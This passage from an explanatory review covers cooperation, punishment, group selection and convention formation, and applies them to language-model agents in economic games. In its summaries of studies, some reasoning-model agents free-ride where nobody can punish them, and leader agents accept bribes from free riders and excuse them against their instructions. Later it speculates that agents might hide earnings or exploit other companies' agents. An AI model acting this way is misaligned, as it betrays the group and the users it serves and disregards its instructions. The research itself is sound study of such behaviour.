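Agents that could choose their links earned 12% more than agents that could only send messages, and their earnings held steady as the cheats arrived. They also saw public reputation scores, so the choice of links may not explain the whole gain. But agents that saw the scores and couldn't choose their links earned only 1,105, less than agents that could only send messages. Ng and Shen cite a larger effect from RepuNet, a 2025 system in which agents track reputations and cut ties with defectors. Cooperation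 in a public goods game rose from 19% to 85% under that system.

Exclusion works only when alternative partners are available, and it too can enforce any rule. Fehr and Gächter describe how British mining communities boycotted shops and expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs during the 1984 strike. These sanctions worked regardless of whether the strike was justified.

### Punishment among language-model agents

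Language-model agents do not reliably use punishment as Fehr and Gächter's students did. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) gave nearly the same game to six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. Four agents played for ten rounds with 20 tokens and a return of 0.4 on each token contributed, and an agent could spend 1 token to take 3 from another. The option to punish raises people's final contributions in this game by about 12 tokens, but the agents' contributions fell at every model size.

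| Parameters | Last-round contribution without punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment for each extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Three of the models punished generous players more than stingy ones. If the last column counts points that each take away 3 tokens, then among the 1.5-billion-parameter agents, a player lost 1.9 tokens to punishment for each extra token contributed, in addition to the usual loss of 0.6. People sometimes punish contributors too, often in revenge for earlier punishment. Teo found almost no sign of revenge among the agents, and at two of the three sizes, they already punished generous players more in the first round.

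The largest model punished low contributors, as most people do. Each extra token contributed then saved about 0.75 in punishment and cost 0.6, so contributing more was slightly profitable, but contributions still did not rise. This fits Teo's finding that the models settle on a level of contribution and hardly revise it as the game goes on. The evidence on whom the models punish is weaker, because their targets changed with model size and wording.

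In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group, then contributed up to 20 tokens to its project, which multiplied the total by 1.6. Members of the sanctioning group had a separate allowance of 20 tokens, and could spend 1 to either give another member 1 or take 3 away.

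A reward only moves tokens from one agent to another, but each punishment token destroys four tokens, the one spent and the three taken. An agent's average earnings should therefore be 40 plus 0.6 for each token contributed, minus whatever punishment destroys. The last column of the table shows the loss calculated this way from the reported averages.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward | Tokens destroyed per agent per round |
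|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 0.50 | 7.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69% | 0.60 | 3.4 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 30% | 0.88 | 10.6 |

In the human experiment on which the game is based, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and about 93% had chosen the sanctioning group by the end. They punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, whereas every language model rewarded more often than it punished. Llama 3.3 70B matched the human level of contributions with hardly any punishment, so the threat of fines is unlikely to explain its cooperation.

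The reasoning models did worse. At high effort, o3-mini earned 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. The 37-token figure comes from one run, and all of these models date from early 2025 or before. o1-mini gave 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time and chose the group without sanctions 72% of the time. For o3-mini at high effort, both figures were 30%, so most of the free riding probably took place where nobody could punish it. o1-mini's explanations included the argument that nothing in the group without sanctions could force anyone to contribute, so giving nothing would maximize its payoff. These results fit Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiments, in which the best reasoning models helped only when the rules made helping profitable.

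In Ng and Shen's market, costly sanctions ranked last of all the arrangements. They attribute this to second-order free riding, in which agents leave punishment to others, but that can explain only part of the result. If every agent had done so, no one would have spent tokens on punishment, and the market should have earned about as much as the one with messages only. It earned 41% less in the first 50 rounds, before the first cheat arrived. Either honest agents were spending tokens to sanction others and losing tokens when sanctioned, or the option to punish discouraged trade, or the single run was unlucky. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, the option to punish helped only some of the models.

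### Paying one agent to punish

A group can avoid the second-order problem by making one member responsible for punishment. *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games* reports that a single designated punisher can keep free riding down in groups of people. The other members have no punishment costs to avoid, and if the group covers the punisher's expenses, the punisher is no worse off for enforcing the rule. However, enforcement then depends on one individual's judgment.

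*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) tested how far language models can be trusted with this job in 4,320 games. Five players each received 10 points per round for 15 rounds, and every point contributed returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to each player. One player was the leader throughout and could fine the others from a budget separate from the leader's own points. In some games, players could also send one another points with a private note, so a free rider could offer the leader a bribe. The leader could accept the points and still fine the free rider.

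All the agents had instructions to maximize their own payoff. Some leaders also had instructions to maximize the group's earnings, and others to put the group first when the two conflicted. In the table, the planted briber is a scripted player who contributes nothing and offers the leader 1 point per round. All the figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the first four columns come from games in which offers and fines stayed private.

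| Leader's goal | Fine for free riders who offered nothing | Fine for free riders who made an offer | Group earnings once transfers are allowed | Further change with a planted briber | Further change when offers and fines are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 7.7 | 1.8 | −8.4% | −14.8% | −15.2% |
| Also the group's | 2.1 | 0.4 | −5.9% | −16.3% | −12.4% |
| Group first | 2.3 | 0.7 | −5.5% | −18.6% | −3.5% |

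Leaders were lenient toward members who paid them, even when told to put the group first. Even a selfish leader loses points by excusing a member for 1 point if a fine would have restored a 10-point contribution, which earns the leader between 3 and 7. Declining an offer raised the contribution of the member who made it by between 1.2 and 2.9 points in the next round.

Claude Haiku 5.5's players, by contrast, almost never offered bribes, but its leaders often fined too heavily. A fine destroys points, and the planted free rider never changed its behavior, so fining it only lost points. With the free rider present and all records public, groups under a leader with selfish instructions earned 58 points per round, compared with the 50 they would have earned with no contributions and no fines.

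In groups with a planted briber, publishing the records lowered earnings in five of the six combinations of model and instructions and made no significant difference in the sixth. Among Luna's players, offers to the leader became 9 to 16 times as large. Members could now see that a free rider was going unpunished, but they could not remove the leader. Baltaji and Varshney disclosed contributions, offers and fines together, so they cannot tell whether members were copying the free rider or reacting to the leader. Disclosure did raise earnings in one case, by 9%, among Haiku groups with no planted briber and a leader who put the group first.

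### Who controls a rule that costs nothing to enforce

Among people, punishing a defector usually leaves the punisher worse off. Centre for Human Progress points out that among AI agents, the system's design determines who bears that loss. A marketplace can reimburse agents for the sanctions they impose, or impose the sanctions itself. A developer can train every copy of a model to punish.

In the worked example, defectors were kept out if 45x > 12, which means that x, the share of punishers, had to be above about 27%. The 5 tokens a punisher spends are not part of this condition and matter only because they make punishers less successful than other contributors, which can push x below the threshold. If punishing is free, that disadvantage disappears, although x can still drift. If punishing is compulsory, x stays at 100% and there are no second-order free riders. A designer can therefore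 make cooperation much more secure than it is in a human population.

Having software do the punishing also protects bad rules. In the population that destroys 12 tokens a round, punishment is voluntary, so the share of punishers can fall below 27%. The rule then collapses and everyone's earnings rise from 8 tokens to 20. When software does the punishing, the rule can't collapse this way. It lasts until the people who control the software change it, however much it harms the agents or their users.

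Ng and Shen's governance program is a small example of such control. The researchers wrote into it a duty to trade as well as a duty to be honest, and it enforced both equally firmly. It fined agents that cheated in more than 40% of their recent trades, produced less than half the usual amount for three rounds, or completed fewer than two trades in five. An agent that withdrew from the market after others had cheated it could therefore receive the same fine as the cheats. Honest agents earned 7% more under this program than with messages alone, and their earnings were more equal than under any other arrangement.

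Letting the agents choose their enforcers gives them some of the control. Baltaji and Varshney cite one study in which elected leaders improved the welfare of groups of agents, and another in which leaders who earned a wage made private deals with voters to keep their posts. In mediation, Ng and Shen's most successful arrangement, the agents proposed and voted on what the neutral program would do. If both sides handed it a trade, neither could cheat, so nobody had to pay for punishment. But the agents could choose only among three actions that the researchers had written.

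## Selection between groups

Punishers never earn more than the contributors in their own group who leave punishment to others. But a group with many punishers can earn more than a group with few, so punishment can still spread if successful groups grow or attract imitators. Group selection is change in a population caused by some groups outgrowing or replacing others. *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2003) traces the idea to Charles Darwin, who argued that a high standard of morality gives a man "slight or no advantage" within his tribe but gives the tribe "an immense advantage" over others.

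### Selection at two levels

The Price equation, in Frank's form, works for groups as well as individuals. Let Z be the share of cooperators in a group, and let W be the average number of successors per member, divided by the average for the whole population. If each group counts in proportion to its size, then

change in the overall share of cooperators = Cov(W, Z) + E(W ΔZ).

The last term covers everything that happens inside groups. Applying the equation again to the members of a single group gives W ΔZ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz), where z is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector. If successors copy their predecessors exactly, Δz is zero, and the two-level equation is

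change in the overall share of cooperators = Cov(W, Z) + E(Cov(w, z) inside each group).

The first term is selection between groups, and the second is the average selection inside them. They can have opposite signs. Powers, Penn and Watson (2012), in *The Efficacy of Group Selection is Increased by Coexistence Dynamics within Groups*, give fitness formulas that the geneticist Sewall Wright proposed in 1945. In a group with a share p of cooperators, each defector leaves 1 + gp successors and each cooperator leaves (1 + gp)(1 − a). Everyone gets the benefit g in proportion to the number of cooperators, but only cooperators lose the fraction a. With g = 5 and a = 0.1, two groups of 100 might develop like this:

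| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Successors per cooperator | 4.5 | 1.8 | – |
| Successors per defector | 5.0 | 2.0 | – |
| Cooperators afterwards | 360 of 460 (78.3%) | 36 of 196 (18.4%) | 396 of 656 (60.4%) |

Cooperators' share falls in both groups but rises by 10.4 percentage points overall. Selection between groups adds 12.1 points because group A grows much faster, and selection within groups subtracts 1.7.

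The gain is temporary if the groups stay apart, because Group A soon makes up nearly the whole population and then only the losses inside it matter. In the model of Powers and colleagues, all groups therefore break up every few generations, their members mix, and new groups form at random.

Randomly formed groups must be small for cooperation to spread, because large ones all have nearly the same share of cooperators. If half the population cooperates and groups mix after every generation, the formulas above show that cooperators gain overall in groups of up to 13 and lose in larger ones. In a group of 13, a cooperator's share of the benefit it creates is slightly larger than what it gives up, so cooperating raises its own number of successors, even though defectors in the same group leave more. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, calls this weak altruism. Strong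 altruism leaves cooperators with fewer successors than they would have had by defecting, and it can spread only if cooperators tend to join groups with other cooperators.

Powers and colleagues found that group selection works over a much wider range of group sizes if cooperators and defectors can coexist inside a group. Cooperators then never disappear from the population, so groups drawn at random keep differing.

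### Traulsen and Nowak's rule

Nowak's condition for group selection, mentioned earlier, comes from a model that he and Arne Traulsen published in 2006. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, describe how it works:

1. The population consists of m groups, whose members play the donation game only with one another.
2. One individual at a time reproduces. Its chance of being the one depends on its payoff compared with everyone else's in the whole population.
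3. The offspring joins its parent's group.
4. If this takes the group past its maximum size n, a random member usually dies. With a small probability q, the group splits in two instead, and a random group disappears to make room.

Only individuals reproduce in this model, but groups of cooperators have more births and therefore split more often. Splits are so rare that every group becomes all cooperators or all defectors long before it divides. A single new cooperator must therefore succeed twice. Its descendants must first take over its group, and then groups of cooperators must take over the population. If payoffs have only a small effect s on fitness, the two probabilities are

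- taking over the group: (1/n) × [1 − (s/2)(c(n − 1) + b)]
- taking over the population from there: (1/m) × [1 + (s/2)(b − c)(m − 1)]

The first is below 1/n because defectors in a mixed group earn c + b/(n − 1) more than cooperators. The second is above 1/m because members of a cooperative group earn b − c each and members of a group of defectors earn nothing. Selection favors cooperators if the product exceeds 1/(nm), the chance that a newcomer would have if all strategies earned the same. Ignoring terms in s², this requires (b − c)(m − 1) > c(n − 1) + b, which simplifies to

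b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2).

When there are many groups, the more exact rule is close to the simpler rule b/c > 1 + n/m. With ten groups, the simpler rule gives a threshold of 2 for groups of ten and 11 for groups of a hundred, while the more exact rule gives 2.25 and 13.5. Under the more exact rule, no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation when there are only two groups. Even above the threshold, a cooperator is unlikely to take over, and in ten groups of ten its chance is only somewhat better than 1%.

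Migration makes the condition stricter. If an offspring moves to another group with probability λ, the threshold rises by λ/q, roughly the number of migrants per split. For ten groups of ten, one migrant per split raises the threshold from 2 to 3, and ten raise it to 12. The rule also depends on weak selection, exact inheritance and groups that split very rarely. More complicated models need not follow the ratio n/m. In *Multilevel selection in multitype populations*, adding groups made little further difference after the first few, while enlarging them shifted the kinds of interaction that evolved first one way and then the other.

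### Is group selection just kin selection?

Lehmann and colleagues derived Traulsen and Nowak's rule with the usual methods of kin selection, which Traulsen and Nowak had doubted was possible. Because a group almost always descends from a single ancestor by the time it splits, relatedness inside groups is 1, its maximum. Lehmann and colleagues concluded that group selection and kin selection are two concepts for the same process, and that presenting them as different mechanisms only causes confusion.

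Smith defines relatedness, for culture as well as genes, as the extent to which individuals who interact share the cooperative trait beyond its frequency in the population. Individuals can therefore be related in this sense without common ancestry. In the example above, the average cooperator belongs to a group with 68% cooperators, and the average defector to a group with 32%. The difference, 0.36, is the relatedness inside the groups. Both descriptions predict the same rise in cooperation.

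Henrich, replying to the psychologist Steven Pinker, accepts that the two systems of accounting are in some sense equivalent but denies that they are equally useful for every problem. He points out that biologists still study sexual selection, although it is a part of natural selection. Smith reports that some theorists consider the equivalence complete, while others accept it only under narrow conditions. The dispute is mainly about cases where the benefit of helping depends on whether the other player helps too.

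The kin selection analysis shows that whether helping spreads depends on who competes with whom, which a description in terms of groups can hide. Helping spreads in Traulsen and Nowak's model because whole groups compete with one another. If relatives compete with each other for local resources instead, a helper's gain comes partly at the expense of other relatives. In some models where each generation replaces the last all at once, this completely cancels the benefit of helping.

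### Why culture might keep groups different

Richerson and colleagues accept that genetic group selection is probably weak outside families. Migration makes groups genetically similar, and selfish individuals do better within every group, which reduces the differences further. They argue that migration erodes cultural differences less, because migrants can adopt local customs while their genes stay the same.

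Conformity can preserve differences between groups despite substantial migration. Suppose that 80% of one group and 20% of another cooperate, and that they exchange a tenth of their members each generation. If migrants keep their habits, the gap between the groups shrinks from 60 percentage points to about 6 in ten generations. But if everyone copies the majority of three random members of their group after each exchange, cooperation settles at about 94% in one group and 6% in the other. This calculation ignores payoffs, and people who copy the highest earners in their own group will copy defectors.

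Punishment reduces that problem. In the earlier example with 20 tokens, an unpunished defector earns 12 tokens more than the contributors, however few defectors there are. When defectors are rare, punishers earn only slightly less than contributors who don't punish. Competition between groups therefore has a far smaller disadvantage to overcome in preserving punishment than in preserving cooperation without punishment. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson made this argument in 2003. In their simulations, groups with more cooperators tended to win conflicts, and copies of the winners replaced the losers. Adding punishment allowed cooperation to last in much larger groups.

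*Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* (Rebers and Koopmans, 2012) tested two predictions of this theory with human players. As predicted, people were more willing to punish defectors when their group was competing with another, but competition did not affect how much they punished cooperators. These results fit the theory but do not show that the willingness to punish came from competition between groups.

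### How slowly groups replace one another

Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated in 1995 how fast this kind of selection could work, using records of warfare and group extinction in New Guinea. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* reports that 10% of clans there died out every 25 years. Some members of an extinct group usually survived, and they often joined the winners, whose customs then spread.

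Suppose that groups without a helpful norm die out at this rate, that groups with it never do, and that random surviving groups fill the vacancies. The odds that a group has the norm then rise by a factor of 1/0.9 every 25 years. The norm takes 42 generations, or about 1,040 years, to spread from 10% of groups to 90%. If groups with the norm fill every vacancy, it takes about 520 years. Soltis and colleagues estimated a minimum of 500 to 1,000 years for a single trait, which is too slow to explain many changes that historians record.

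Norms can spread faster if people copy successful groups or move to them. This works best for customs that outsiders can see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of antennas on boats, which show neighboring crews that a crew uses radio. Other crews might never copy a good bookkeeping system, because they can't see it, but it could still spread if crews without one went out of business.

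### What the critics dispute

Smith has no doubt that larger and better organized societies have displaced smaller ones, as when farmers replaced hunter-gatherers. The dispute is about what keeps groups different and whether such displacement explains why individuals cooperate.

One version of the theory relies on people copying the majority even when this is against their interests, but Smith finds little evidence of such copying. In economic games, people tend to copy high earners, which often reduces cooperation because the highest earners are the most selfish. People also adjust how much they cooperate to their circumstances without copying anyone, so different circumstances can lead to different levels of cooperation between societies.

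A version based on punishment is more plausible, because people who would be punished for breaking a norm don't need to be altruists to follow it. But it assumes that norms govern what people do, and they may not always. Smith cites the Mukogodo of Kenya, who say they prefer sons but invest more in daughters. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues go further in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015), arguing that modest punishment can sustain a great deal of cooperation without any selection between groups. If they are right, cooperation does not depend on competition between groups, though such competition may still affect which norms spread.

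The weak evidence for human conformity matters less for AI agents. A company can give all its agents the same system prompt, which keeps them alike even if none of them tends to follow the majority. It is harder to find groups of agents that compete in the way group selection requires.

### What counts as a group of AI agents

A norm can spread by group selection only if groups differ in how their members act, the differences carry over to new groups, and the differences affect the groups' success. Three kinds of group meet these conditions to different degrees.

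| Group | Do groups differ? | Do they reproduce? | Do they compete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team with a shared reward | Yes, if teams have different weights or prompts | Yes, when a developer copies the best teams | Yes, to be copied |
| One company's deployment | Partly, since many companies use the same models | Partly, when the company expands or others copy its set-up | Yes, for customers |
| Users of one model | Yes, though users add their own prompts | Yes, when new users join or a new model inherits its tendencies | Yes, for users, but helping others may not attract them |

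Teams are the clearest case of selection between groups, because a developer can create many of them and choose which to copy. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, did this at DeepMind with small reinforcement learners, well before today's language-model agents. Five agents at a time played one of two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, for which it gets no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so agents that quickly pick everything ruin the orchard for the whole group.

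Agents learned from the apples they collected plus an inner reward, which a small neural network calculated from what all five players had recently earned. Learning changed an agent's behavior, while a slower process of selection and mutation changed the inner rewards. Wang and colleagues compared several arrangements:

- With no inner reward, groups ended up earning nothing in Cleanup and about 400 apples in Harvest, roughly what they got by picking as fast as possible.
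- When each agent had its own inner reward and random teammates, groups did no better in Cleanup and only moderately better in Harvest. Selection favored selfish inner rewards.
- When agents with their own inner rewards played with others that had recently been about as cooperative, groups did very well. The same matching without inner rewards achieved nothing.
- When all five players had the same inner reward, and selection judged it by the group's total earnings, groups did equally well with random teammates.

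In the last arrangement, all the agents in a group had the same inner reward, so an inner reward could not gain an advantage by making one agent exploit the others. Selection on inner rewards therefore acted only between groups. Selection on each agent's learned behavior still depended on what that agent earned.

The inner rewards that evolved differed between the two games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other agents' earnings rewarding. Harvest seemed to need a more complicated rule, perhaps to stop agents from taking too many apples. A developer who wrote one rule by hand for both games might therefore have chosen badly for one of them.

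Wang and colleagues point out that this is not a standard case of group selection, because the agents' behaviors were constantly paired with different inner rewards. They compare a shared inner reward to a cultural norm, which can spread because the groups that hold it succeed, whatever happens to particular members. The agents knew exactly what everyone else had earned. Agents that work for different users would rarely know this, and some might have reason to hide their own earnings.

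A company's deployment is a weaker case. Agents that share information or finish each other's tasks can help the company win customers. But rivals cannot see its private prompts, so the rules that make its agents work well together may spread no faster than the lobster crews' bookkeeping. If the company also keeps only the best individual agents, teammates compete for the same places and selection within the group returns. As a rough comparison, Traulsen and Nowak's rule requires b/c to exceed about 1.05 for 100 teams of five agents, but 501 for four companies with a thousand agents each.

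Competition between companies also rewards agents only for helping their own side. An agent that cheats another company's agents can raise its own company's earnings while lowering a competitor's. The norms that spread may therefore combine loyalty within the company with exploitation of those outside it.

The users of one model hardly form a group in the relevant sense, since their agents also deal with agents running on other models. If agents running on one model always help and agents running on other models never do, the helpful model's users earn less than the others, as cooperators do among randomly matched strangers. Users who compare earnings will leave that model, so selection between models works against helping. This changes only if the helpful agents direct their help to one another or to others with a record of helping.

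## How conventions form and tip over

Helping strangers declines in a population because each agent does better by refusing, but many of the rules that agents need involve no such temptation. For example, two agents that edit the same files must agree on who writes first, what counts as finished, and who checks the work. Any of several rules would be stable once most agents followed it, so the main questions are how agents arrive at one and how hard it is to change later.

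### How one name wins

The standard model of this process is the naming game, which Luc Steels introduced in 1995 and Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues simplified in 2006. Agents meet in random pairs and try to use the same name for an object. The speaker says a name it knows, or invents one if it knows none. If the hearer already knows the name, both forget all their other names. If not, the hearer adds it to its list. With four agents, a game might go like this:

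1. Eve invents Q and says it to Finn. Both now know Q.
2. Gita invents M and says it to Hugo. Both now know M.
3. Eve says Q to Gita, who adds it and now knows both names.
4. Gita meets Finn and happens to say Q. Finn knows it, so Gita forgets M.
5. Three agents now use only Q. Hugo will learn Q from the next one who speaks to him, and will forget M the next time he hears Q.

If Gita had said M in step 4, M could have won. Nobody in the game knows which name is ahead, but a name that gets ahead tends to stay ahead. Suppose that only Q and M remain in a large population, that a share a of the agents knows only Q, a share b knows only M, and a share c knows both. When a Q-only agent speaks to one who knows both, the hearer becomes Q-only, which happens in a share ac of conversations. M gains in the same way in a share bc. All other kinds of meeting favor the two names equally on average. Over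 one round, in which there are as many conversations as agents, the lead a − b therefore grows by about

c(a − b).

If the names Q and M are equally common, the population settles at 38% who know only Q, 38% who know only M and 24% who know both. One name then gains a small lead by chance, and that lead doubles about every three rounds.

### Which convention lasts longest

The naming game treats all names alike, but conventions can differ in what they pay. Suppose that two agents write a report together, and that each can review either its partner's half or its own. A fresh reader catches more mistakes, so both do best if they review each other's work. But an agent whose partner reviews only itself gets no review at all. The payoffs to the agent on the left are these:

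| | Partner reviews the other's half | Partner reviews its own half |
|---|---|---|
| Review the partner's half | 4 | 0 |
| Review your own half | 2 | 3 |

If a share p of the population reviews its partners, an agent that does the same earns 4p on average, while an agent that reviews its own half earns 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p. Reviewing partners is therefore better only if p exceeds 60%. Each rule is stable once everyone follows it.

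In *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young (1993) asked which of several stable rules a population will follow most of the time if people occasionally make mistakes. His players choose the best reply to incomplete information about what others have done. When mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all of its time at one equilibrium, which he calls stochastically stable. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) analyzed a related model and also found that continual mutation leaves far fewer equilibria in the long run.

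The stable rule is the one that takes more simultaneous mistakes to dislodge. Suppose 24 agents each choose the best reply to what the group did in the previous round, but pick the other rule by mistake 10% of the time. A group that reviews partners' work switches to reviewing its own when at least 10 agents err in the same round, which happens about once in 19,000 rounds. The reverse switch takes at least 15 simultaneous errors, which happens about once in 1.9 billion rounds. In the long run, the group spends nearly 100,000 times as long reviewing its own work, although everyone would earn a third more by reviewing partners' work.

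The long-run outcome can take a very long time to arrive. If agents err only 1% of the time, even the easier change takes nearly 60 trillion rounds on average. When mistakes are rare and the group is large, the group will usually still be following the convention it happened to adopt first. Stochastic stability is most useful for small groups, for agents that err often, and for comparing how easily two conventions break down.

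### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a version of the naming game with four language models: Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each with 70 billion parameters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each population had 24 agents, all running on the same model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if they matched or lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw both players' choices and the points from its own last five interactions. The prompt described a game with one other player and never mentioned a population, and nothing rewarded agents for group-wide agreement.

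All the populations agreed on a letter anyway. Populations of three of the models had established a convention by round 15, and those of Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement, in a similar number of rounds, and so did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

Some letters won much more often than others. When the whole alphabet was available, single agents' existing preference for A explained this. But Flint Ashery and colleagues also found what they call collective bias, a preference that appears only when agents interact. When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only Q or M, they chose M 50.8% of the time on their first move, with an empty memory. That is not significantly different from a coin toss, but all 40 populations settled on M.

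The bias came from how the agents responded to their memories. At first, Llama 3.1 agents treated the letters almost equally, repeating their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switching 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. By the third interaction, they favoured M. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, an unbiased agent would have chosen Q 85% of the time, but the model did so only 45% of the time. Such asymmetries accumulate as agents meet others who already lean towards M. The base version of Llama 3.1, which was not trained to follow instructions, also developed a bias, so instruction training cannot be the only cause.

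The evidence is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose populations settled on M in 26 of 40 runs. Tossing a fair coin 40 times gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) replaced the letters with socially loaded words and varied the size of the group. An agent that remembers up to five interactions and chooses between two words can have only 1,365 different memories, so the researchers recorded a model's probability of choosing each word given each memory. They then used these probabilities to simulate very large populations without calling the model again.

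Interaction sometimes strengthened single agents' preferences, sometimes created new ones, and sometimes reversed them. Llama 3.1 agents on their own preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to choose "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models behaved almost identically, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents chose "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents chose "his".

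Larger groups were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose with group size, from 63% in the smallest groups shown to 72%, 98% and then 100%. Above some size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000, groups that reached agreement always agreed on the same word. In large populations, early luck averages out, so the model's tendencies determine the result. Two companies that deploy many copies of the same model could therefore end up with the same convention without communicating. The pattern had a few exceptions, such as large Llama populations that never settled on "old" or "young".

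### Overturning a convention

A committed minority, a group that always uses an alternative, can overturn an established convention. The group can be much smaller than half the population, because each agent it wins over also influences others. Suppose that agents in a large population use whichever name most of their last five partners used. If 10% are committed to a new name, the other agents hear it in about 11% of their interactions. They rarely hear it from three of their last five partners, so only about 1% of them use it at any given time. But if the committed share exceeds about 17%, converts make the new name common enough to win further converts, and the old convention collapses.

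Damon Centola and colleagues tested with people whether a minority can overturn an established convention. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change* describes ten groups of 20 participants, who earned money by agreeing on a name. Once a group had settled on one, confederates of the researchers pushed for a different name. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reports that minorities that reached the critical size consistently overturned the established behavior. Flint Ashery and colleagues give the threshold from this experiment as 25%.

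They ran the same kind of test on their language-model agents, starting from populations in which every agent remembered only one of the two letters. The table compares the size of the minority needed to overturn a convention with the bias described above.

| Model | First choice is M | Runs that settled on M | Minority needed to overturn M | Minority needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 67% | 46% |
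| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 13% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 42% | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a tipping threshold close to the human figure, and it also had the least collective bias. For the other models, the threshold depended on which letter the population was using. A single committed agent among 48 could move a Llama 3 population from Q to M, but moving it back took six. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. Llama 2 populations gave up M only when 16 of the 24 agents were committed, a two-thirds majority.

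The thresholds are not strictly comparable between models. The Llama 3 tests used larger populations, a memory of three interactions instead of five, and only three runs each. For the other models, a minority counted as large enough only if it won within 30 rounds, so a smaller one might have succeeded eventually. The difference between the two letters within each model is more reliable, and it means there is no general tipping point, such as 25%, that a designer could rely on.

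### Emergence or recall

Language models' training data includes writing about coordination games, and in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the agents may simply be reproducing results from it. They showed the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what to do after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. They were less reliable at predicting that everyone would converge, though many did.

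Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation's code cuts an agent's list of names down to the last one that matched, which would produce agreement regardless of what the model had learned.

In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend this rule as a standard part of the naming game. They say that it explains why two agents agree, but not why many pairs that begin with different names end up with the same one. They also asked the models whether they faced one player or a population, and every model answered one player. An agent that followed the advice for two players and stuck to its first successful name would delay agreement in a population. They argue that a minority would not overturn the convention if the models were replaying a known ending, and that recall cannot explain why Llama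 3.1 abandons Q unprompted.

The reply is convincing about which convention wins, because Llama 3.1 could not have learned from a textbook that it would prefer M after a particular sequence of matches and mismatches. It is less convincing about how agents choose. A model could learn from its training data to match its partner, and this habit alone would make it yield to a large enough minority. The reversals therefore rule out that the agents memorized which convention wins, but the agents could still have memorized the strategy that produces it.

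A better test would be to train two models on the same text, with everything about coordination games and conventions removed for one of them. If groups of both models agree equally fast, recall of that literature is not the cause. An easier test would compare the 14 models. If recall drives agreement, models that cannot predict convergence should also converge less often when they play. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model has seen, or examining a model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes the game. They doubt that disguising the names would be enough.

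The dispute matters most to researchers who want to use language models as stand-ins for people. It matters less for predicting what AI agents will do, because deployed agents have been trained on the same literature. Exposure to the literature can also affect how people play. Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

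### Following the majority

Agents in the naming game see only their own partners. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) instead showed each agent a list of all the others and the opinion each supported, either "k" or "z". The agent then stated which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and received no reward.

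Let m be the majority's lead, which runs from −1 if everyone supports z to +1 if everyone supports k. For nine of the ten models, the chance of choosing k closely followed the formula

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

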